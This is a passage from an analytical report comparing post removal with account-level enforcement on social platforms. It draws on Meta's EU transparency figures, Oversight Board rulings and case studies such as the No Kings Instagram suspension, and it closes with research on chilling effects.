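The most useful comparison of posts and accounts comes from Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Instagram* (2025), which covers the EU from January to June 2025, before the LLM rollout. The percentages below are calculated from Meta's counts. The last two columns separate accounts closed under the Account Integrity policy from all other closed accounts.

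| | Posts removed | Accounts closed | Closed under Account Integrity | Closed on other grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 14.3 million | 43.7 million | 37.2 million | 6.5 million |
| Share automated | 86% | 92% | 99% | 52% |
| Complaints | 1.5 million | 11.9 million | 8.5 million | 3.4 million |
| Restored after a complaint | 0.56 million | 4.6 million | 2.9 million | 1.7 million |
| Restored, as a share of complaints | 37% | 39% | 34% | 51% |
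| Restored, as a share of all removed or closed | 3.9% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 26% |

Instagram closed three accounts for every post it removed, and restored eight accounts for every post it restored. Complaints about accounts and posts succeeded about equally often, but people were much more likely to complain about a closed account than a removed post.

Both sides of the comparison mix different kinds of enforcement. Nearly half the removed posts were spam, which a platform recognizes largely by behavior. Without spam, software made 74% of the removals and 41% of complaints succeeded. The Account Integrity column comes closest to actor-based enforcement, but the policy covers repeat offenders as well as accounts with a "clear violating purpose" or "close linkage" to a violating network. At 37 million in six months, the column presumably also includes large numbers of automated fakes. If Meta closed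 a resident's account because the contractor's fakes had joined her group, the data would not distinguish her account from a bot's.

The last column is the most surprising. The only other ground Meta names is fraud, so most of these users had presumably broken a content rule badly enough to lose their accounts. Software made only half of the decisions, yet Meta reversed a quarter of them. These figures may seem to show that judging the speaker works better than judging the speech.

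### Why reversals are a poor measure of error

The share of closed accounts that a platform later restores doesn't show how many mistakes it made, because the share also depends on how many fake accounts it closed. Suppose a platform closes 900 fake accounts and, by mistake, 100 real ones. Sixty of the real users complain and get their accounts back, so the platform has restored 6% of the accounts it closed. The next month it closes 9,900 fake accounts, again closes 100 real ones by mistake, and again restores 60. The restored share drops to 0.6%, although just as many real people lost their accounts.

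The share of complaints that succeed is no more reliable, because it depends on who complains. Suppose a platform makes 1,000 post removals and 1,000 account closures, 100 of each are wrong, and reviewers decide every complaint correctly.

- Among the removed posts, 20 of the wronged users complain, and so do 30 of those who broke a rule. The platform reverses 20 of 50 decisions, or 40%.
- Among the closed accounts, 80 of the wronged users complain, and so do 320 of the others, because they have more to lose. The platform reverses 80 of 400 decisions, or 20%.

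The error rate is 10% in both cases, but anyone who read reversals as errors would think post removal twice as inaccurate.

Human reviewers also make mistakes, and Meta warns that "not all restores are errors and not all errors are restored". On Instagram, 78% of complaints about intellectual property removals succeeded, compared with 16% for hateful conduct. Some of the intellectual property complaints probably succeeded because the rights holder withdrew a claim, which doesn't make the removal a mistake at the time. Similarly, someone whose account Meta closed as a suspected fake may get it back after confirming her identity. Whether the closure was an error depends on whether the suspicion was reasonable, which the figures don't record. For hateful conduct, the low success rate could mean that the removals were sound, or that reviewers misread the posts the same way the software did.

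The speed of review gives some reason to doubt that people examined complaints closely. The median complaint on Facebook and Instagram took 0.9 hours to decide, and Instagram's EU users alone filed about 66,000 complaints a day about closed accounts. Meta said in March 2026 that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. If people had decided all of these complaints, they would have had little time to examine each one.

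Meta also reports an automation overturn rate, the share of automated decisions it later reversed. For Instagram posts, the rate was 6% in Spanish and 7% in English, but 21% in Dutch and 22% in Danish. Differences in how often users complain could explain some of this gap, but it is large enough to suggest that the software is less accurate in smaller languages. If so, a Danish user faces a higher risk of a wrong decision than a Spanish one, even under rules that concern only the content of a post.

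Totals for all platforms hide such differences. In *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), the European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users had appealed since the law took effect. The Commission presents this as a success for users' rights, which it is, but the figure doesn't separate posts from accounts.

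### Outside reviewers

Independent bodies have no stake in the original decision, so their reversals should be better evidence of enforcement errors. Appeals Centre Europe, an out-of-court body under the Digital Services Act, checks whether platforms followed their own rules. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026. Where the Centre could examine the material, it overturned 52% of post removals and 35% of account suspensions.

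The second figure rests on fewer than 150 cases, although more than 5,000 eligible users had challenged a suspension. To review a suspension, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that broke the rules, but in the vast majority of cases the platform could not or would not supply it. Sometimes it sent the text of the user's profile instead. The Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline reported that Meta had provided relevant content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 account cases. Platforms may have sent the material mainly when it was easy to find and supported their decisions, which would lower the reversal rate. They also withheld about two-thirds of the removed posts, so the 52% figure has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

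The procedure suits content-based enforcement. A Romanian user, for example, lost a TikTok account for hate speech. The Centre read the post and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok accepted the decision. If a platform suspends someone because of their devices, timing or contacts, there may be no offending post for the Centre to review. Most of the suspended users lost their accounts under the platforms' account policies.

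When the platform sends nothing, the Centre decides for the user by default. Defaults made up 72% of its roughly 10,200 decisions. A resident could therefore win without anyone reviewing the evidence against her, and she could still stay suspended because the decision isn't binding.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

On June 4, 2026, the Oversight Board ruled on a permanent ban and found Meta's criteria for egregious cases too open-ended, as Bell (2026) reported that day in *Even Meta's Oversight Board thinks its rules for banning accounts are baffling*. The Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case* describes the facts. An Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. In a third post, he called her a whore and claimed, without evidence, that she had had sex with a public figure.

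The journalist complained to people she knew at Meta. On its first review, the company removed only the insult. On its second, it recognized the other two posts as threats and disabled the account. Meta also showed the Board two posts it considered typical of the account. One used an anti-gay slur against politicians, and the other called for the deportation of a couple the user alleged were from a religious minority. The account had received many other strikes in the previous twelve months.

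The Board agreed that the threats justified a permanent ban and that the other three posts broke the rules, but it criticized Meta's process. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly, which left the journalist at risk and deprived the user of chances to change his behavior. Meta does not publish the restrictions it places on Instagram accounts before it disables them. The Board received more than 750 public comments on the case and noted that people had complained to it about lost accounts since it began work in 2020.

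The Board set out principles for all social media companies. Companies should tell users clearly what can get an account disabled, and give detailed reasons when they disable one, including any part played by automation or a government request. Users should be able to explain themselves in writing on appeal, human reviewers should take edge cases first, and companies should publish meaningful data on disabled accounts. The Board also wants companies to share information about accounts that credibly threaten serious violence. This would help people like the journalist, but it could also spread one company's mistake to the others.

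After Donald Trump's suspension from Facebook, the Oversight Board asked Meta to publish figures on account restrictions. Meta now lists that recommendation as complete because its EU reports contain those figures. The reports don't cover users outside the EU, and they give the numbers of restrictions and reversals but no measure of accuracy.

The case is narrow evidence about errors. Meta chose it, and the ban depended on what the user had posted, so the Board didn't have to weigh inferred coordination or a suspected purpose. Meta's clearest errors were failing to act on threats visible in the pictures, which it corrected only after the victim used personal contacts.

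### Takedown reports

Reports of networks removed for coordinated inauthentic behavior are the main public record of enforcement against coordination. François and douek counted 157 campaigns that Facebook had disclosed by the end of August 2021, compared with 65 for Google, 38 for Twitter and three for Reddit. These counts can't show which platform had or caught the most campaigns, because Twitter's public archive included only operations it could attribute to a government, and Google never defined what it was counting.

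Platforms may not report every network they find. Facebook promised to report them all, but François and douek point out that nobody outside the company could verify that it did. When they wrote, Twitter had added nothing to its archive for about eight months, although its investigators were still acting against operations.

The usual format also does not include accounts that a platform removed by mistake and later restored. In 2019, Twitter admitted that it had wrongly linked 228 accounts to Russia and now thought they were connected with Venezuela. It corrected its view of who ran the accounts but did not question whether they were fake.

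In October 2020, Facebook's *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, by Gleicher, promised examples from gray areas where deceptive and acceptable behavior are hard to tell apart. According to François and douek, no second report had followed a year later. They also suggest that platforms may disclose less as policies on inauthentic behavior expand. The first disclosures were easy because the accounts were fake and had no privacy to protect. Once a rule covers real people, a platform has a fair reason to withhold details, so outsiders are least able to check enforcement when innocent users are most at risk.

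Meta published its reports monthly in 2020 and now publishes them twice a year. It skipped one in mid-2025 while it changed the format. It also describes some takedowns in its reports under the EU's disinformation code. X, formerly Twitter, announced the suspected Chinese bot farm in August 2026 without naming any accounts, whereas the old archive had let outsiders read the posts.

Meta revised its policy in December 2025, partly to keep real communities online when an operation has infiltrated them. The change suggests that the old rule had mistakenly caught some of these communities, but Meta gave no number.

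### Comparing the error rates

Meta restored 3.9% of the posts it removed from Instagram in the EU in the first half of 2025. A few months later, it found that about one in ten removals across its services was a mistake. If that error rate also applied to the Instagram removals in the EU, more than half of the wrongly removed posts stayed down.

For accounts, the only available figure is the share restored, 10.5%. The true error rate could be lower if many owners got their accounts back by passing an identity check that Meta had good reason to require. It could also be much higher if people whose accounts were wrongly closed give up as often as people whose posts were wrongly removed seem to. The data therefore support the claim that closing accounts led to far more reversals than removing posts did, but not the claim that it was less accurate. The data don't include a count of reversals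 for accounts closed because of coordination or inferred intent.

The EU's new template includes the accuracy, precision and recall of automated systems. These measures are broken down by service and language, according to Kieran Maynard, who has combined the first reports in a dashboard. Neither breakdown separates accounts closed for their links to a network from posts removed for slurs.

A platform could produce the missing figure without much difficulty by drawing a random sample of closed accounts, sorting them by the ground for closure, and having people with access to the account records decide each case again. Meta already audits random samples of its moderation decisions, and it regularly audits the accounts it bans under its policy on dangerous organizations. It mentioned those account audits in December 2025 but did not include the results.

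## Cases of account and network enforcement

Because Meta has not published its audits of banned accounts, most of what outsiders know about wrongly closed accounts comes from individual cases. A well-documented case can show which signal led to a penalty, how long the penalty lasted and whether a rule about content would have prevented it, but not how common such mistakes are.

### The No Kings suspension

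The No Kings Coalition, which organizes protests against President Donald Trump, held a national day of action on October 17, 2026, to encourage early voting before the November elections. By its own count, millions of people took part in nearly 3,000 events. At about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time that day, Meta suspended the coalition's Instagram account. Nobody could see the page, and the people who ran it could not log in.

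In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that Meta did not respond for about 90 minutes. At 3:03 p.m. the page became visible again, and Meta admitted by email that it had been wrong to take the account offline. The administrators could not get back in until 5:41 p.m., or 5:33 p.m. according to a Bloomberg story in Business Standard, *Claude AI tool triggered No Kings Instagram suspension, says Meta* (2026). So the page was offline for about an hour and a half, and the organizers could not post to their followers for just over four hours of a one-day event.

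Meta gave two explanations. On Saturday its vice president of communications, Andy Stone, blamed automated systems that had reacted to what looked like too much posting, sharing or commenting. He called the suspension "clearly" an error. The organizers did not accept this explanation. According to a news aggregator's summary, NefoGO's *Meta Apologizes After Automated Error Suspends Voting Rights Protest Group on Instagram*, they said they had shared only a handful of updates and some livestreams.

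On Sunday Stone gave a different cause, saying Instagram's engineers had found that the account's "reading" activity had set off the security system. A tool from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at roughly four times the normal rate, and Meta's system treated this as bot activity. Stone said an automated review about an hour later found that the account should not have gone down and restored it, but that returning the administrators' access took longer. He apologized again but, as Business Standard noted, did not say which Claude tool it was, who was running it or what it was doing for the account.

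If heavy posting and commenting had caused the suspension, any protest that got enough people talking would put its organizers' account at risk, and opponents could get an account suspended by flooding it with comments. If someone's reading tool caused it, the tool presumably had access to the account. A volunteer may have been using it to collect posts from local events, but that is a guess.

The coalition's reply came in stages. On Saturday night No Kings (2026) urged supporters to follow it on platforms that Meta does not own. Its letter of October 19, sent after the second explanation, called Meta's public comments insufficient and asked eight questions, including:

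- which actions had allegedly broken which policies, and whether Meta would release its enforcement logs
- whether Meta had been in contact with the Trump administration about the protests
- how far AI agents were involved in building, monitoring or running the automated systems
- whether Meta would guarantee human review, within an hour, of every automated decision about midterm content

The coalition also asked why the hashtag #NoKings had stopped loading on Instagram's desktop site for part of the afternoon. If the hashtag did stop loading, a limit on one account's reading speed can't fully explain it, since other people's posts used the hashtag too. An unrelated fault or heavy traffic could also have caused this.

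Five Democratic senators then wrote to Zuckerberg and asked whether a person or an automated process had made the decision (IANS's *US Senators press Meta over No Kings lackout* (2026)). Fourteen state attorneys general followed on October 26. One of them, Dan Rayfield, said that Meta owed the public a clear explanation of what had gone wrong (Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Calls on Meta to Protect Legitimate Political Activity* (2026)). The attorneys general also asked whether Meta had acted against other legitimate election-related accounts. No evidence has emerged that Meta targeted the group for its politics or that the administration was involved in the suspension (IANS's *Meta faces scrutiny over political speech* (2026)).

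### A speed limit instead of a judgment of intent

It would be easy to file this case under "AI misreads a protest", but on Meta's account nothing read the protest at all. The system measured how fast an account was requesting pages. A simple version of such a rule is

flag the account if its requests per minute > k × the normal rate

where k is a number the engineers choose. Stone's description suggests that Meta's rule also considered the pattern, since he mentioned abrupt and sequential requests. A rule like this has a sensible purpose. People who copy Instagram's data in bulk read far faster than anyone browsing, and so does a thief who has just taken over an account and is looking through it.

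The language model in this case did reading for the coalition. Nothing in Meta's explanations indicates that an LLM moderator examined the account's posts or tried to infer the coalition's intent. An LLM may have been involved in the automated review that correctly restored the account, though Meta hasn't said so. The case is therefore not evidence that language models infer intent badly. It does count against actor-based enforcement in the broad sense, which includes rules on behavior, because Meta closed the account over conduct unrelated to what the account said.

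A reading limit is also a poor way to judge an organization. Suppose an ordinary user opens five pages a minute. Five volunteers sharing one account on the busiest day of the year, each reading at that rate, would open 25 pages a minute, more than the Claude tool did. The order of the requests might still identify the tool, but the rate alone would not distinguish it from the volunteers.

Meta's decision to hide the page is harder to defend than the flag. People use an Instagram account both to read other people's pages and to publish their own. If the reading looks suspicious, Meta can slow it down, cut off the tool or ask the administrators to log in again, and still leave the page visible to followers. Hiding the page meant that people looking for a polling event lost information because of how quickly somebody's software had been reading. Asking the administrators whether the tool was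 theirs would probably have settled the matter within minutes. Unlike the questions Bot-Mod asked its agents, this one is about a fact, and an administrator can prove the answer by switching the tool off.

Three days after the suspension, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board (2026) said that Meta's mistake-prevention systems should have caught the error. They also asked why the account had not been in cross-check, a program in which people review decisions about certain important accounts before Meta carries them out.

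### X's 200,000 accounts

In August 2026, X announced that it had taken down a bot farm of roughly 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. X presented the takedown as a success, and hardly anyone has claimed to be a victim of it. About 200 of the accounts had argued that data centers push up household electricity bills, strain the grid and leave ordinary families subsidizing wealthy companies. Some posted cartoons of data center operators getting rich.

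TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* describes the bot farm's posts as amplifying legitimate concerns of US citizens, many of them based on real data. X agreed that the debate was legitimate but objected that the accounts could manipulate it. X suspended the accounts under its Authenticity policy, which concerns who is behind an account, so it did not have to find fault with any of the arguments.

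X released its own description of the network and some screenshots, but it did not say how it had connected the accounts to one another or to China, how many people they reached, or what the other 199,800 or so had been doing. Outsiders can't tell whether the accounts shared a device, a payment method or only a style. If one in every thousand suspended accounts belonged to a real person wrongly included, that would be 200 people, about as many as the accounts that made the news.

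The takedown may have harmed people who kept their accounts. A council member who heard about an announcement like X's could wonder whether the forty residents are real. Republicans have called on the FBI to investigate sentiment against data centers as a Chinese operation, according to a TechRadar headline, although many of the opponents are Republicans themselves.

Renée DiResta, who analyzed such networks for years at the Stanford Internet Observatory, welcomed the takedown but not the way X reported it. In DiResta (2026), *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*, she calls it X's first public takedown in years and recalls that platforms, including the old Twitter, often gave outside researchers the posts they had removed. Between 2019 and 2024, the Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations. In her experience, outside evidence sometimes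 supported a platform's description of a network and sometimes didn't.

She cautions that a platform's private records, such as network addresses, log-in patterns and device information, may give it confidence that somebody runs a network from China, but don't always show who that is, whether the government directs them, what they want or whether they achieve anything. If she is right, even the best account records fall well short of proving intent, and an LLM moderator with only the posts would have far less evidence.

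DiResta also warns that "evidence of *effort* is not evidence of *impact*". In October 2022, Twitter released posts from six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections, and it linked three of them to China and three to Iran. Of their 705,864 tweets, 592,333 (84%) got no likes. DiResta has a stake in the argument, since it would restore the kind of work she used to do. But her numbers agree with Linvill's finding that the data center accounts he traced on X had no engagement.

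X may still have been right to suspend the accounts. Fake accounts clearly break its rules, and a rule that judged only content would have left up all the data center posts. But X's case for the suspensions depends on its own unverified claims.

### The "Resisters" event

Facebook faced the problem of real people inside a fake network as early as July 31, 2018, when it removed 32 pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram for coordinated inauthentic behavior. One was a page called "Resisters", which had created an event to protest a white nationalist rally planned for Washington that August, a year after the deadly one in Charlottesville.

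Fake accounts ran the "Resisters" page, but the protest it was hosting was real. Five legitimate pages had agreed to co-host the event and had posted information about transport and meeting places. About 2,600 users had marked themselves interested, and more than 600 had said they would attend. Facebook disabled the event page about ten days before the protest was to begin, contacted the co-hosts and notified the users. Local activists objected that they had been organizing a real protest and that Facebook's announcement made it look like a foreign invention. The protest went ahead, and the counter-protesters far outnumbered the white nationalists.

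Facebook relied on a connection between accounts. It said that an account it had previously tied to Russia's Internet Research Agency had once been an administrator of the "Resisters" page for seven minutes. Facebook did not then claim to know who was behind the new network, whose operators had hidden their location more carefully than those of earlier networks. The evidence that the page was inauthentic appears sound, and nobody has made a serious case that Facebook should have left it up.

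Disabling the event is harder to justify, because most of the people it affected had deceived no one. Facebook could have removed "Resisters" as a host, told everyone why and left the event with the five real pages. It presumably disabled the event because a deceptive page had started it. If that is the test, the contractor could get the residents' event disabled by setting it up himself, waiting for them to join and letting Facebook discover him.

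Meta now makes an exception for real communities that an operation has infiltrated, which would make a narrower response easier today. It is less clear whether the exception covers a community that an operation created and real people then took over. A content rule would have left the event up without raising that question, but it would also have left up the fake host, and the activists would not have found out who they were working with.

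### Election restrictions in Brazil and Florida

About ten days before the first round of Brazil's 2026 presidential election, Meta stopped the campaign page of the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, from running political ads. Martins (2026), in *On Eve of Brazil Elections, Meta Content Moderation Decisions Raise Questions*, reports that Meta told the campaign that "some of its activities don't follow our rules" without saying which activities or which rules. The campaign appealed and asked for its advertising account back within six hours, according to Luiz (2026), *Meta restringe anúncios de Lula a 10 dias do 1º turno*. Meta had lifted the restriction by the end of the month.

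On the same day, Meta took down the Instagram profile *Revelando Brasil*, which had published a popular video the day before about alleged links between Lula's opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, and several scandals. Meta later reversed this decision too. It is unclear from the timing whether the profile was removed because somebody disliked the video, because automated systems flagged the sudden activity that a fast-spreading video produces, or because the video attracted mass reports.

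By mid-October, Lula's supporters were alleging account bans and suppressed reach, and his campaign had complained to Brazil's electoral court (Dias (2026), *Meta Moderation Failures Loom Over Brazil’s Runoff Presidential Election*). Lula had finished behind Bolsonaro in the first round. Meta admitted to a one-hour shutdown of the campaign's ads and a bug in counting views, but denied bias. It said that about 70% of the measures against Lula's accounts had followed court orders (Morales (2026), *Meta Admits Lula Glitches, Denies Bias*). Band's *Meta admite falhas e remove perfis irregulares após ação de Lula* adds that Meta removed some profiles it considered irregular after Lula's side took action. By October 22, prosecutors, courts and UN experts had responded to the dispute (The Rio Times (2026), *Meta Election Restrictions in Brazil, 22 Oct*).

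The 70% figure is useful but doesn't show whether Meta was biased. If Meta took 100 measures against Lula's accounts, judges ordered about 70 and Meta decided on about 30 itself. To tell whether 30 is a lot, a reader would need the number for Bolsonaro's accounts and some idea of how much each side posted and how often it broke the rules. A candidate whose team advertises twice as much should expect more mistaken restrictions even from an unbiased system.

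The Oversight Board's co-chairs gave the most specific explanation, saying that Meta had over-enforced its fraud policies against Lula's ad accounts and should have sent the case to a team of expert reviewers. Fraud rules fall awkwardly between judging speech and judging the speaker. Anyone who reads a fraudulent ad can see the fraud, but fraud systems also look at payments, log-ins and changes in spending, and an election campaign that suddenly spends heavily looks odd by those measures. If a particular ad had been deceptive, a content rule would have removed that ad and left the rest running.

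In *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*, published on the evening of the US elections, Wallace (2026) discusses these restrictions alongside the No Kings suspension and the wrongful removal of a Florida Senate candidate's page by Meta's automation. Meta blamed errors in its systems in all three cases.

The word "error" covers several different failures. In the No Kings case, the rule apparently worked as designed but caught an innocent account because fast reading is only weak evidence of abuse. More testing for software faults would not have helped. A miscounted view is an ordinary bug, which can be fixed without changing policy. In the case of Lula's ads, the Board's description suggests that Meta applied a reasonable rule to the wrong account. When a platform says only that its systems made an error, the people affected can't tell whether it will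 happen to them again.

### The Hansons and JuneteenthNY

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business through Facebook and Instagram accounts with nearly a million followers. In March 2026, Meta notified her that it had flagged the accounts for deletion, saying they broke its rules on fraud and deception. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, recounts the case from a *New York Times* investigation.

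Defending Meta, spokesman Daniel Roberts said that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff, the figure from its rollout of language models. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the *Times* had asked about.

If that is true, the Hansons' case is not evidence against LLM moderators, and critics who used it that way were mistaken. But the 13% figure compares the new models with people, not with the software that banned the Hansons. Meta has given no comparison with that older software, which made most of Instagram's account closures in 2025. The reply also doesn't explain the appeal. Constantin describes an automated rejection, while Meta said in March that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. A person who looked at the accounts should at least have been able to tell Hanson which lesson or advertisement was fraudulent.

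A content rule would have required that answer before the ban. The Hansons live in the European Union, so they could presumably also have appealed to an out-of-court body such as Appeals Centre Europe, regardless of what Meta's message told them about further reviews. The Centre would have asked Meta for the offending post, and in most account cases Meta has not supplied one.

The case of another banned account supports content rules less clearly. Athenia Rodney has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years. Meta deleted the group's accounts over alleged child exploitation material, but hackers had seized them. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* intervened.

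Constantin does not say what the hackers posted. If they did post such material, Meta would rightly have removed it at once under a content rule, and would also have closed the account under a strict one. Information about the speaker could have protected Rodney. A log-in from an unfamiliar device, a changed password and a sudden break with 17 years of family-friendly posts would all have suggested that someone else was using her account. Meta could then have frozen the account, removed the material and given Rodney back control.

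### Country labels on X

In November 2025, X added an "About this account" panel that shows the country or region an account operates from, the date it joined and how often it has changed its username. Within a day, users had found popular accounts that posted as American supporters of Trump but showed locations in Eastern Europe, Africa or South Asia.

X did not suspend accounts over the label. Its panel leaves the post and the account up and shows readers where the account operates, which helps them judge whether to believe the profile. This is a rather good fit for the problem of inauthentic accounts, because the deception is the mismatch between what the profile claims and where the account operates. Showing "Nigeria" does little harm to the credibility of a Nigerian who writes about American politics under his own name, but a good deal to that of somebody posing as a veteran from Ohio.

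The labels can still do harm. X's head of product, Nikita Bier, conceded at the launch that the feature had rough edges, and X soon removed the account-creation location, which was unreliable for older accounts. Travelers and VPN users can appear to be somewhere they aren't. X let users in some countries show only a region, since a government could use the exact location against them. Readers may also treat a foreign label as proof of bad faith. The language models that Germani and Spitale tested changed their ratings of a text when they learned the author's nationality, and people may do the same.

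A correct location label can also mislead by omission. Location labels expose foreigners who pretend to be locals, but the contractor's forty accounts would all be labeled "United States", as would the residents' accounts, so the labels would not show that one contractor runs all forty.

### The cases compared

| Case | What the platform judged | Signal | What it said later | How long the harm lasted | A content rule alone |
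|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Kings, 2026 | How one account used Instagram | A Claude tool reading in rapid bursts | An error, with two different causes | Page hidden for about 90 minutes, organizers shut out for about four hours | Leaves the account up |
| Suspected Chinese accounts on X, 2026 | Who ran about 200,000 accounts | Undisclosed | Stood by the suspensions | Apparently permanent | Leaves the data center posts up |
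| "Resisters" event, 2018 | Who ran the host page | Links between fake accounts | Told co-hosts and attendees the host was fake | Event gone ten days before the protest | Leaves the event and the fake host up |
| Lula's campaign ads, 2026 | The advertising account | Fraud rules, by the Oversight Board's account | Admitted wrongly blocking ads | One hour in the shutdown Meta admitted | Removes only an ad that breaks a rule |
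| Hanson teaching accounts, 2026 | The accounts as a business | Alleged fraud and deception | Older tools made the ban | More than a week | Requires a fraudulent post |
| JuneteenthNY, 2026 | The account and its alleged material | Alleged child exploitation | Older tools made the ban | Until the *Times* intervened | Removes any such material and perhaps the account |
| Country labels on X, 2025 | Where an account operates | Connection data | Conceded some errors | No penalty | Shows no label |

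Most of the cases in the table are there because enforcement against an account went wrong, so the last column makes content rules look better than they deserve. The Oversight Board's statement includes two failures of content rules. Meta removed a post with a slogan against Iran's supreme leader that protesters chant as political rhetoric, because its literal words wish him dead, and it removed a satirical picture of the American candidates Kamala Harris and Tim Walz. In both cases, information about the setting or the speaker's purpose would have helped. In the Iranian case, Meta also added a strike and temporarily limited the author's ability to create content and take part in groups. That was still milder than the penalties in the table's account errors, which silenced a campaign or closed a business.

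### Which mistakes become news

A more general problem with the table is that its cases are not a random sample. A wrongly closed account becomes news if its owner has followers, a press office or a senator willing to write a letter, and the forty residents have none of these. Correct removals also go unreported, because operators who lose fake accounts don't want to discuss it with reporters.

A hypothetical platform closes 1,000,000 accounts in a year, 10,000 of them by mistake. Ten of the accounts closed by mistake have more than 100,000 followers. Reporters learn of five of those ten and about two of the other 9,990.

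- The public reads about five large accounts and two small ones.
- Large accounts make up 71% of the stories, but only 0.1% of the mistakes.
- If publicity gets the large accounts back within a day and the others wait a month, most of the reported suspensions last a day and nearly all of the real ones last a month.

The stories also contain no information about the error rate. The newspapers would carry the same seven stories if the platform had closed only 20,000 accounts, but half of its decisions would then have been wrong instead of one in a hundred.

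More than 60,000 users have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and have people review appeals, and the *Times* asked the company about five accounts. In the first half of 2025, Instagram restored 4.6 million accounts in the European Union alone after complaints. The press covered hardly any of those cases, or the cases of users who never complained.

Platforms, by contrast, publicize the takedowns they are proud of. X described the 200 accounts that had touched on a subject in which its owner has a business interest and said almost nothing about the rest. Someone who read only company announcements would think that platforms mostly suspend spies, rather than protesters, as newspaper coverage alone would suggest.

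Selection also affects the question of political bias. The No Kings Coalition and Lula's campaign are both on the left, but their cases are weak evidence that Meta favors the right. Both were large and in the middle of an election, and people were already watching Meta's politics closely, so an error against either was almost certain to be reported. An equally wrong suspension of a small conservative group might have gone unnoticed. The attorneys general were right to ask which other election accounts Meta had acted against. The Oversight Board's co-chairs similarly complained that Meta cites counts of removed accounts and stored ads but has no public measure of how well its enforcement works. The Board first asked for one after Brazil's 2022 election.

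Even so, a single case can show how a mistake happens. The No Kings suspension shows that a limit on reading speed can hide a publisher's page, which is enough to justify separating the two penalties. The "Resisters" case shows that removing one fake host can take down five genuine ones. How much effort a platform should spend on the problem depends on how often it occurs, which neither case shows.

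Meta could also make embarrassing suspensions rarer by adding No Kings and every presidential campaign to cross-check, so that people review decisions about those accounts before they take effect. This would not make the detector more accurate. The remaining mistakes would fall on accounts like the residents', which are too small to be added to the list or covered by newspapers.

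## Surveys and experiments on chilling effects

A resident who sees a neighbor lose an account may decide to keep her opinion of the data center to herself. Her decision does not appear in removal counts, complaints or newspaper stories, because the platform has done nothing to her. Lawyers call it a chilling effect when fear of a penalty keeps people from saying things the rules allow. Researchers cannot observe posts that were never written, so the evidence comes from surveys and from comparisons of what people did before and after something changed.

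### Fear, uncertainty and mistakes

The classic account of chilling effects is *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, by the legal scholar Frederick Schauer (1978). As Penney (2022) summarizes it, a speaker who is sure her words are lawful may still stay silent because the rule is vague, a court may rule wrongly and a defense is expensive, much as the Supreme Court reasoned in *Counterman*. Schauer did not count deterrence that a law intends, such as discouraging real threats, as a chilling effect.

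Schauer regarded this as a branch of decision theory, so a simple formula can express it. A person posts if

v > p × L

Here v is the value of the post to her, p is the chance that the platform will wrongly penalize her for it, and L is what she would then lose. Suppose L is 1 if she loses the post and 500 if she loses her account, with its photographs, messages and contacts.

| | Chance of a wrongful penalty | Loss | Expected loss |
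|---|---|---|---|
| Content rule, removes the post | 1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Account rule, closes the account | 0.1% | 500 | 0.5 |

The account rule makes a tenth as many mistakes but deters fifty times as strongly. If the residents' values of v are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the content rule silences 0.5% of them and the account rule silences 25%. The account rule would have to wrongly penalize at most one post in 50,000 to deter no more than the content rule.

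The numbers are invented, but Instagram's EU users complained much more often about closed accounts than about removed posts, which suggests that people mind losing an account far more than losing a post.

The contractor might lose only 1 when he has to replace a fake account. Even if the platform catches him half the time, his expected loss is 0.5 per post, the same as that of an honest resident who faces a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake. His client is also paying him to take the risk.

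The formula depends on the chance the speaker believes she faces, which may be far from the true one. Under a content rule, she can lower that chance by choosing other words. Under a rule against accounts with a "clear violating purpose" or "close linkage" to a bad network, she can only guess at what would help. She might leave the residents' group, decline to use the template or wait a week before posting. An account rule can therefore discourage people from organizing even if they continue to post.

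Penney doubts that people reason this way. He cites psychological research showing that they often don't weigh costs and benefits and seldom know the law. He also cites a review that found the effects of deterrence "modest to negligible". In his view, people mostly conform to what they think others expect, and a threat aimed at them personally affects them most. If he is right, the formula overstates the effect of a written policy that hardly anyone reads and understates the effect of a neighbor's suspension. Penney (2016) points out in *Chilling Effects* that Schauer himself conceded that his assumptions about behavior were "most likely unprovable".

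### What people say they would do

*Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports a March 2014 survey of 1,212 internet users that compared several threats by asking participants how they would react to hypothetical scenarios.

| Scenario | Less likely to speak or write about certain topics | More careful about what they say |
|---|---|---|
| They receive a legal threat about something they did online | 75% | 81% |
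| The government monitors online activity | 62% | 78% |
| A friend posts about receiving a legal notice | – | 76% |
| A vague law bans cyberbullying | 39% | 69% |
| An internet company monitors online activity | – | 61% |

The vague law had the weakest effect in the first column, and 47% said it would make no difference to them. This supports Penney's view over Schauer's emphasis on uncertainty. By analogy, a loosely worded clause in Meta's policy may silence few people until someone they know loses an account.

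Participants were also asked what they would do if they thought the legal notice was mistaken: 34% said they would challenge it, 36% would not and 30% didn't know. Among those who were unwilling or unsure, 81% mentioned the cost. Complaining to a platform is usually free, but it may not seem worthwhile. In a Czech survey, CEDMO's *We Have European Rules, but No Protection*, 8% of people said a platform had deleted something of theirs in the past year. Half of them appealed, and 14% of those who appealed succeeded. So only about 7% of the people affected got their content back through an appeal, which is too few to reduce the expected loss much.

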